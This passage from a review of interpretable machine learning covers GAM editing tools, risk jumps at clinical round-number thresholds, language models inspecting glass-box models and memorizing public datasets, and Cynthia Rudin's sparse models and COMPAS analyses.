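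The other survey results were worse for both tools. About two-thirds of respondents rated the model as ready to deploy, and rearranging the names did not significantly change that rating. For any type of plot, at most 6% could accurately describe what the score measured. About half didn't understand the score at all, and they often mistook it for the model's prediction. Respondents with more machine learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

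### Redrawing a curve

The 2015 pneumonia paper had suggested that a doctor could correct a dangerous curve by hand, but doing so required programming. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a free editor that runs in a web browser. It displays one curve at a time. The user selects a stretch of the curve and can then:

- drag it up or down
- replace it with a straight line
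- set it to the level of either end, or to its average
- make it only rise or only fall
- delete its effect by setting it to zero.

The fourth tool changes the curve as little as possible, giving more weight to bins with more patients. Suppose three neighbouring bins have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the user wants the curve to rise. With equal numbers of patients in each bin, the tool averages the last two scores, giving 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the third bin held three times as many patients as the second, the last two scores would both become 0.35.

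After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected stretch, or for a group such as women. A second panel compares the affected patients with everyone else and ranks the features by how much the two groups differ. A third keeps a history of the edits, with the user's reasons, and lets the user undo any of them.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the pneumonia model, in which predicted risk drops after age 100. With a physician's advice, they raised the predicted risk for the oldest patients to that of slightly younger ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004. The edit affected 28 patients in the sample, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two more of them. The second panel showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women. But the sample came from the training data, so these figures don't measure how the edited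 model would perform on new patients.

A physician on the team also edited a model built from the records of 26,564 children to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physician removed a peak in risk at a body temperature of about 96°F, which had no physiological explanation, and several small dips at high temperatures. The physician also raised the risk for very low blood pressure readings, although many of these are probably measurement errors, because missing a child with sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Even after these edits, the model still partly reproduces doctors' past decisions about whom to treat, because it learned which children had received treatment for sepsis.

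In the formal evaluation, the seven data scientists each spent about an hour with a model of loan defaults. They rated the tool 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all gave it 7 for enjoyment. The study tested whether people already familiar with GAMs liked the editor and could use it, but not whether their edits improved the model or whether doctors outside the team could use it safely.

The participants also disagreed about what needed editing. The loan model predicted that people with almost no debt were less likely to repay than people with a little. Five of the seven participants thought this made sense, since such applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five still raised the score, one because they thought a model shouldn't lower people's scores for having no debt. Another wanted to ask finance experts first. One participant worried that "anyone behind the model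 can just add whatever relationship they want". The history panel would record such an edit but wouldn't prevent it.

### Deaths at round numbers

The group has sometimes used the oddities in its curves to study medical treatment itself. In *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (2022), Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues applied a glass-box model to four datasets and looked for sudden changes in patients' risk of death. The latest version, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025.

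Medical guidelines often use round numbers because doctors can remember them. Two common scores for intensive-care patients, for example, have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL for creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. An invented example shows how a cut-off can leave a mark on a risk curve. Suppose that the risk of death, in per cent, is 5x without treatment and 10 + x with it, where x is a laboratory measurement. The two lines cross at 2.5, so doctors should treat everyone above that level. If they wait until 3, the results are:

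| Measurement | Treated? | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | No | 12.5% |
| Just below 3 | No | 15% |
| 3 | Yes | 13% |
| 4 | Yes | 14% |

Risk drops by two percentage points at the cut-off, and patients at 4 do better than healthier patients just below 3. If the cut-off were 2.5, the curve would bend there but not drop. A sudden fall in risk at a round number therefore suggests that treatment may start too late.

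Lengerich and Caruana's team found both patterns in real records: jumps near clinically important round numbers, and sicker patients who died less often than healthier ones. In the 2022 version, they estimated that the second pattern accounts for 8,000 excess deaths a year in the United States among patients with moderately raised creatinine, who are more likely to die than patients with severely raised creatinine.

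The location of the jumps is good evidence that medical practice causes them, because there is no biological reason for a sudden change at a round number. It is weaker evidence about what doctors should do. Several treatments may start at the same cut-off, and doctors also consider facts missing from the records, so patients on either side may differ in other ways. Chang's experiment with artificial outcomes also showed that tree-based models can produce jumps where none exist. The estimate of 8,000 deaths also depends on the assumption that moderately ill patients would benefit from the care that severely ill patients receive. A trial that randomly assigned patients near a cut-off to earlier or later treatment would test this directly.

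*Using Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2022), which Lengerich, Nori and Caruana wrote with Bosschieter and others, applied EBMs to complications for mothers and babies. Researchers outside the group have used EBMs to predict readmission to intensive care and the risk of stroke. None of the group's medical studies described here shows that one of its models has guided patients' care. The edited sepsis model came closest, as Wang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a large hospital would adapt it for use and that they planned to monitor its performance there.

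### Giving the graphs to a language model

Checking dozens of curves takes an expert a long time. In *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs* (2023), Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to check them. An EBM curve is a series of flat steps, so a list of intervals and scores describes it exactly. The whole pneumonia model came to 43,592 tokens (words or pieces of words), too many for GPT-4 to process at once, but no single graph needed more than 2,345. The team therefore supplied one graph at a time, asked GPT-4 to summarize each and point out anything surprising, and then had it combine the summaries.

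GPT-4 found several real oddities. It flagged that risk fell at heart rates above 170 and at creatinine levels above about 5, and suggested that patients with very high creatinine might receive more aggressive care. It also listed the fall in risk at higher blood pressure as surprising, which is probably a false alarm, since low blood pressure is a well-known danger sign in hospital patients. Lengerich and colleagues had no list of the real problems in the model, so they couldn't measure how many GPT-4 missed or how often it was wrong. They call the results preliminary.

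One answer they count as correct shows how easy these graphs are to misread. Asked about the average risk of an 82-year-old patient, GPT-4 found the right step on the age curve, +0.29, and converted it to a 57.2% risk of death. But +0.29 is only what age adds to the baseline. With the baseline of −2.105 from the 2015 paper, the total is −1.815, or a risk of about 14%. Many of Kaur's respondents made the same mistake when they took a feature's score for a prediction. GPT-4 had only the graph, so it should have asked for the baseline.

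A more serious problem is that the expected answer may already be in a language model's training data. The pneumonia records were private, but the 2015 paper included the model's graphs. When the team asked the older GPT-3.5 for surprises without giving it a model, it made up five, including effects of smoking and winter. GPT-4 replied that it had no graphs to interpret.

Bordt then studied how much language models memorize of public datasets. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 several rows from a data file and asked for the next one, word for word. Nobody can work out a Titanic passenger's name and ticket number from the previous rows, so a model that consistently gets them right must have been trained on the file. Both models could reproduce the opening rows of all six popular datasets tested. There was evidence that they had also memorized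 later rows in four of these, including the Titanic passenger list. There was no sign of memorization for five newer or less accessible datasets.

Bordt and colleagues measured the effect on test scores by asking the models to make predictions from 20 examples and changing how the data looked. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in predicting which Titanic passengers survived.

| Version of the data | GPT-4's accuracy |
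|---|---|
| Original | 96% |
| Names and some digits changed | 82% |
| Columns renamed and numbers rounded | 80% |
| All names removed and numbers rescaled | 65% |

Logistic regression scored 79%. The first change hardly affected the prediction problem, so most of GPT-4's apparent lead came from memory. On the datasets GPT-4 hadn't memorized, minor changes made little difference, and it never beat logistic regression. Its accuracy usually fell without the column names, which suggests that it was relying on general knowledge.

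A language model's general knowledge makes it useful for finding a suspicious curve. Memory of a particular dataset won't help with a hospital's private records, but it is hard to tell from a test on a well-known dataset whether the model is using general knowledge or memory.

These results are from old models, but researchers have kept working on the problem. Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen developed tests for a wider range of language models in 2025. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Latent Knowledge of Public Tabular Datasets in Large Language Models*, argue that asking for exact rows is too crude, and use multiple-choice questions instead. If they are right, a dataset that passes Bordt's tests may still be contaminated. Capano and Böhler (2026), in *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, study the same problem in large models built specifically for tables,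 a family that includes TabPFN-2.

A better test is to plant flaws that could not have appeared in any language model's training data. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) did this in 24 models, including boosted trees and neural networks. A recent language model, which could only submit invented patients and receive the predictions, found the planted flaws in 96% of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose also found nearly all of them. In 2023 Lengerich and colleagues thought the language models of the time were unlikely to be able to explain black-box models directly, and gave this as a reason to use GAMs. That reason is now weaker, at least for finding flaws of this kind.

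The language model was much less reliable when it suggested new medical relationships. About one in nine of the unexpected relationships it reported held up in later patients. That was twice the rate for pairs chosen at random, but lower than the rate for the strongest candidates from an ordinary regression analysis.

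## Cynthia Rudin's school: shared aims, different models

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University leads another group that builds readable models for high-stakes decisions. Her group and Caruana's have written a paper together, but they usually build different kinds of models and approach post-hoc explanation differently.

Rudin came to the subject by working with the power company Con Edison to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. The data included barely readable repair tickets, inspection results and cable records going back to the nineteenth century. Scallan (2026) interviewed her about the project for the website AIhub in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*. Rudin started with a black-box method, but its repair suggestions made no sense. When she switched to very simple models, the power engineers could read them and point out mistakes in both the models and the data.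 Accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes.

Caruana's group started from a trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility and tried to reduce it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that such a trade-off must exist. When the grid data were held constant, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the large gains came from correcting the data after examining the models.

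Rudin's and Caruana's groups both hold that a readable model can often match a black box on tabular data, where each column has its own meaning. Rudin counts additive models as interpretable and cites Lou's 2013 paper. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues submitted an additive model instead, and it won a prize.

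### Why a simple model might be enough

In the interview, Rudin argues that simple models can perform as well as complex ones when outcomes are noisy. Whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime, for example, depends partly on chance and on facts that nobody recorded. She says this uncertainty makes it harder to tell simple and complex models apart statistically. She and her collaborators have proved results of this kind under what she calls very general conditions.

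Suppose a complex model predicts correctly for 80% of people and a simple one for 79%. On a test set of 1,000 people, each figure has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test can't reliably show which model is better, though a test on a million people could. Failing to find a difference is therefore weaker evidence than showing that the two models are equally good.

Rudin also relies on the Rashomon set, which is all the models of a given type that fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from the Japanese film *Rashomon*. She argues that if many different models fit well, some are probably simple, and some may also satisfy other requirements such as fairness. She adds in her 2018 paper that these models may be hard to find. The argument doesn't establish how simple they will be, so it supports a GA2M with 56 graphs as much as a list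 of three rules.

### Three rules or 56 graphs

Rudin's group often aims for the list of three rules. Its CORELS algorithm looks for the list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point. CORELS uses mathematical bounds to discard large families of lists without trying them, and it can prove that no other list has a lower total. On the Florida records behind the COMPAS debate, it took less than a minute to find this model:

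1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

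Another of the group's algorithms, RiskSLIM, produces point scores with small whole numbers. One score for predicting reoffending adds a point for facts such as two or more prior arrests, and subtracts a point for being 40 or over. A total of 0 means a 26.9% risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%.

An EBM comes with no comparable proof. Boosting never replaces earlier trees, so a better additive model of the same size may exist. An EBM also normally keeps a curve for every feature.

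Rudin argues for small models partly because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Small models also leave less room for typing errors. If staff enter 130 answers on each form by hand and get 1% of them wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake. With five answers, about 5% will. Typing errors matter less for a hospital model that takes its inputs from electronic records, although those records contain errors too.

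Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that intensive care units use a small model, the RiskSLIM score 2HELPS2B, to make treatment decisions about critically ill patients. No equivalent use appears so far in the medical studies from Caruana's group.

The main objection from Caruana's side concerns rare groups. Chang's study found that a sparse GAM could hide an effect of race and predict less well for some small groups, although that model was greedy and not one of Rudin's. The CORELS formula shows why an optimal model can have the same problem. People over 70 made up only 0.5% of the COMPAS records, so with λ = 0.01 the algorithm would reject even a rule that corrected every error about them. A smaller λ would allow that rule, but also others, making the list longer. The proof of optimality doesn't rule out the problem, because it applies only to the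 chosen balance between error and length.

Rudin and colleagues accept part of this. They write that accuracy almost always suffers when a model becomes extremely small, and that the sparsest model isn't always the easiest to understand.

### Whether to explain black boxes

In a 2018 paper, Rudin urges people to stop using post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. Such an explanation is usually a second model that imitates the black box. If the imitation were perfect, it could replace the black box. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation misrepresents the black box in the other 10% of cases, and a user may not know which ones.

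The two models can agree closely and still use different information. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the American data, so an imitation could use race to copy a score that doesn't take race as an input. Some explanations also leave out too much. For one photograph, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a neural network relies on, looked almost the same for the label "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

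Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. She acknowledges that companies have a reason to resist, since it is hard to charge for each use of a formula that anyone can copy.

Caruana's group also prefers glass-box models, but it studies post-hoc methods and includes them in InterpretML so that data scientists can compare the two approaches. The audit by Tan and colleagues suggests another use for post-hoc methods. An outsider can't replace a secret score that a court already uses, but can build an imitation of it and look for problems. Rudin's warning still applies to what the auditor concludes from the imitation.

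A recent experiment supports her doubts about accuracy. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) applied post-hoc methods to an EBM and compared the resulting feature rankings with the model's true ranking, which anyone can calculate. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model, scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME, which fits a simple model around individual cases, never scored much above 0.63, and its ten strongest features included only about six of the true ten. These are overall rankings from one dataset, so they don't show how often an explanation of a single prediction is wrong.

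### Sparse additive models

Both groups work on generalized additive models (GAMs). Rudin and colleagues' 2021 survey lists them third among ten "grand challenges" for the field. They ask how to keep GAMs simple and how to use them to find faults in data, with Caruana's asthma case as an example. They also suggest that modeling the effect of age as a smooth rise plus a separate jump at retirement might be easier to interpret than a jagged curve.

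Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models*, recast the problem as choosing steps. They replace a feature such as age with many yes-or-no columns (at least 30, at least 31, and so on). Each column with a non-zero weight adds one step to the age curve. The algorithm minimizes the prediction loss plus a penalty, λ0, for each step. If λ0 is 5, a step must lower the total prediction loss by more than 5 to be kept.

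Finding the best set of steps is too slow on large problems, so the algorithm repeatedly tries swapping one step for another. To save time, it calculates the most that a new step could reduce the loss. If the loss has slope α when the new step's weight is zero, and the model has a small penalty λ2 on squared weights, this limit is α²/(4λ2). With α = 0.1 and λ2 = 0.001, the limit is 2.5, so if removing the old step raised the loss by 4, the algorithm can reject the swap immediately.

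On the FICO credit data, Liu and colleagues reduced 1,917 possible steps to 19 in under five seconds, with accuracy comparable to black-box models. The method stops when no single swap improves the model, without proving that the result is the best possible. In this respect it is closer to EBM than to CORELS.

Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, went on to approximate the whole Rashomon set. They charge a model λs each time one of its curves changes height between neighbouring bins. A model belongs to the set if its total loss, including penalties, stays below a limit, often 1% above the lowest loss. The approximation works as follows:

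1. Fix the positions of the steps, so that only their heights can change.
2. Find the heights with the lowest loss. Around that point the loss is shaped like a bowl, and the models below the limit form roughly an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each height.
3. Adjust the ellipsoid until it is as large as possible while nearly all the models inside it are still below the limit.
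4. To study models with fewer steps, force neighbouring heights to be equal. This takes a slice through the ellipsoid, and calculating the slice takes less than a thousandth of a second. Building a new ellipsoid takes at least five minutes.

The ellipsoid is longest in the directions where a bin's height can change a lot without affecting the fit much. When one height moves by d, the loss rises by about ½hd², where h is roughly proportional to the share of cases in that bin. The height of a bin with a hundredth as many cases can therefore move about ten times as far for the same rise in loss.

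Zhong and colleagues used the method to examine a sudden dip in an intensive-care model's curve for blood oxygenation. Of 10,000 models sampled from the ellipsoid, 7,012 had the dip, and some of the others had an upward jump in the same place. The bin held only about one patient in 8,000, so the data hardly determined its height. A step that an EBM might keep for a very small group is therefore not necessarily right. The proportion of models with the dip depends on the loss limit and the sampling method, so it does not mean that the dip has a 70% chance of being real.

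The same method can limit how far a user can edit a model by hand. GAM Changer allows any edit, even one that makes the model much less accurate. Zhong and colleagues instead find the model in the Rashomon set closest to the user's request. When they asked for a diabetes model without a jump in its blood-pressure curve, the closest model in the set still had a small jump.

### A joint paper on missing values

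Caruana and Rudin worked together on *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023). Its first author, Zhi Chen of Duke, was also a joint first author of the Rashomon paper. The 2023 paper uses EBMs, and one of its examples is the pneumonia dataset that recorded normal heart rates as zero.

Heart rate was missing, and recorded as zero, for 91% of patients. The EBM subtracted 0.04 from the log-odds of death at zero but added 0.22 for all rates from 38 to 125, a range in which it had no data. If a hospital began to record normal heart rates, the model would overestimate those patients' odds of death by about 30%. Chen and colleagues corrected this by lowering the curve across that range to about its level at zero. The correction assumes that the missing rates were normal and that risk is the same across the whole range.

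Chen and colleagues also used EBMs to test whether values are missing completely at random, meaning that every patient is equally likely to lack them. The test gives missing values their own code. Since an EBM's curves average zero, the score for that code should be close to zero if the gaps are random. They compared this method with the established Little's test by deleting ages from intensive-care records in 200 random and 200 non-random ways at each level of missingness.

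| Share of ages missing | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random gaps wrongly flagged, Little's test | 3.5% | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Random gaps wrongly flagged, EBM test | 8.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Non-random gaps detected, Little's test | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-random gaps detected, EBM test | 91% | 88.5% | 89% |

Chen and colleagues emphasize that their test raised fewer false alarms at the two higher levels. But both tests should flag about 5% of random gaps, and Little's test came much closer to that while detecting every non-random case. The EBM test can also miss gaps that depend on other features but add nothing to the prediction. Its advantage is that the graph shows whether patients with missing values are at higher or lower risk than others.

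### Two reconstructions of COMPAS

The groups reached different conclusions about COMPAS. Tan's audit imitated the score with an additive model and found that COMPAS rated black defendants as riskier than their outcomes justified. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue that such imitations are unreliable because the public records lack many of the answers that COMPAS uses, and that these gaps can distort the imitation's curves for age and race.

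Rudin and colleagues tried instead to isolate the effect of age. According to its documentation, the score adds up terms for age, age at first arrest, criminal history and other questionnaire answers. At any age, the lowest scores should belong to people with no criminal history and no other risk factors. The researchers therefore plotted the raw score against age and traced the lower edge of the points. The documentation implies a straight line, but the edge bends. It falls by 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that.

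ProPublica had concluded that COMPAS scores depend on race, using an analysis that assumed the scores change linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues fitted their own curve for age and subtracted it from the scores. They found that the scores don't necessarily depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

The two reconstructions also differ on the youngest defendants. Tan's imitation gave 18- and 19-year-olds a low risk, while Rudin's age curve is highest for them. Rudin and colleagues warn that young people may have fewer of the unrecorded risk factors, which would lower the imitation's curve.

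Rudin and colleagues' own method assumes that the score is a sum, that only the two age terms can lower it, and that the data include a lowest-risk person at most ages. They couldn't fully check these assumptions because they had none of the 12 answers on work and education or the 10 on drug use. Their result shows that COMPAS could work without using race, but not that it does. It is also compatible with Tan's audit, which didn't show that COMPAS takes race as an input. They conclude that courts should use transparent models, which would make such reconstructions unnecessary.

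### The shared claim in 2026

The September 2026 study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on data from 442,067 people in a US health survey. The models had to identify the 5.7% who said a doctor had ever diagnosed them with a heart attack. The table gives the AUCs of six models, including CatBoost, which uses boosted trees, and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tabular data.

| Model | All features | Without angina diagnosis and chest scan |
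|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Random forest | 0.8907 | 0.8407 |
| EBM | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | 0.8930 | 0.8430 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

The right-hand column is more useful, because an angina diagnosis or a chest scan may be a consequence of the heart disease that the model is supposed to find. Before the study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a margin of 0.005 for calling the EBM non-inferior, or not meaningfully worse than a rival. The EBM met that standard against all nine rivals. However, all ten models scored within 0.0045 of each other, which is less than the margin, and logistic regression was only 0.0025 behind the EBM. The study is good evidence that a black box gains almost nothing on this task, but a poor test of whether an EBM can match complex models when they have a real advantage.

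Removing the two features lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly 11 times the spread between models. This fits Rudin's experience with the power grid, where understanding the data mattered more than the choice of algorithm. The study included no rule lists or point scores, so it provides little evidence of how much accuracy her smallest models lose.

Giles Hooker is more cautious. In a 2026 paper on confidence intervals, he, Fang and their colleagues write that "inherently interpretable models can sacrifice performance". They cite Rudin's work just before this but give no result to support the remark, and they later describe EBMs as comparable to the best boosting methods. The remark is compatible with the other evidence, since Rudin's group agrees that very small models usually lose accuracy, and the early GA2M performed much worse than a random forest on the letters task.

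Results on tabular data may not hold for images or text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin's 2021 survey acknowledges that neural networks have an advantage there. Her group has built image networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or the wing bars, with parts of training images. The group reports accuracy comparable to black-box networks on 200 kinds of birds. A user can see which comparisons led to the answer but can't follow how the network calculates the similarities, so it is less transparent than an EBM.
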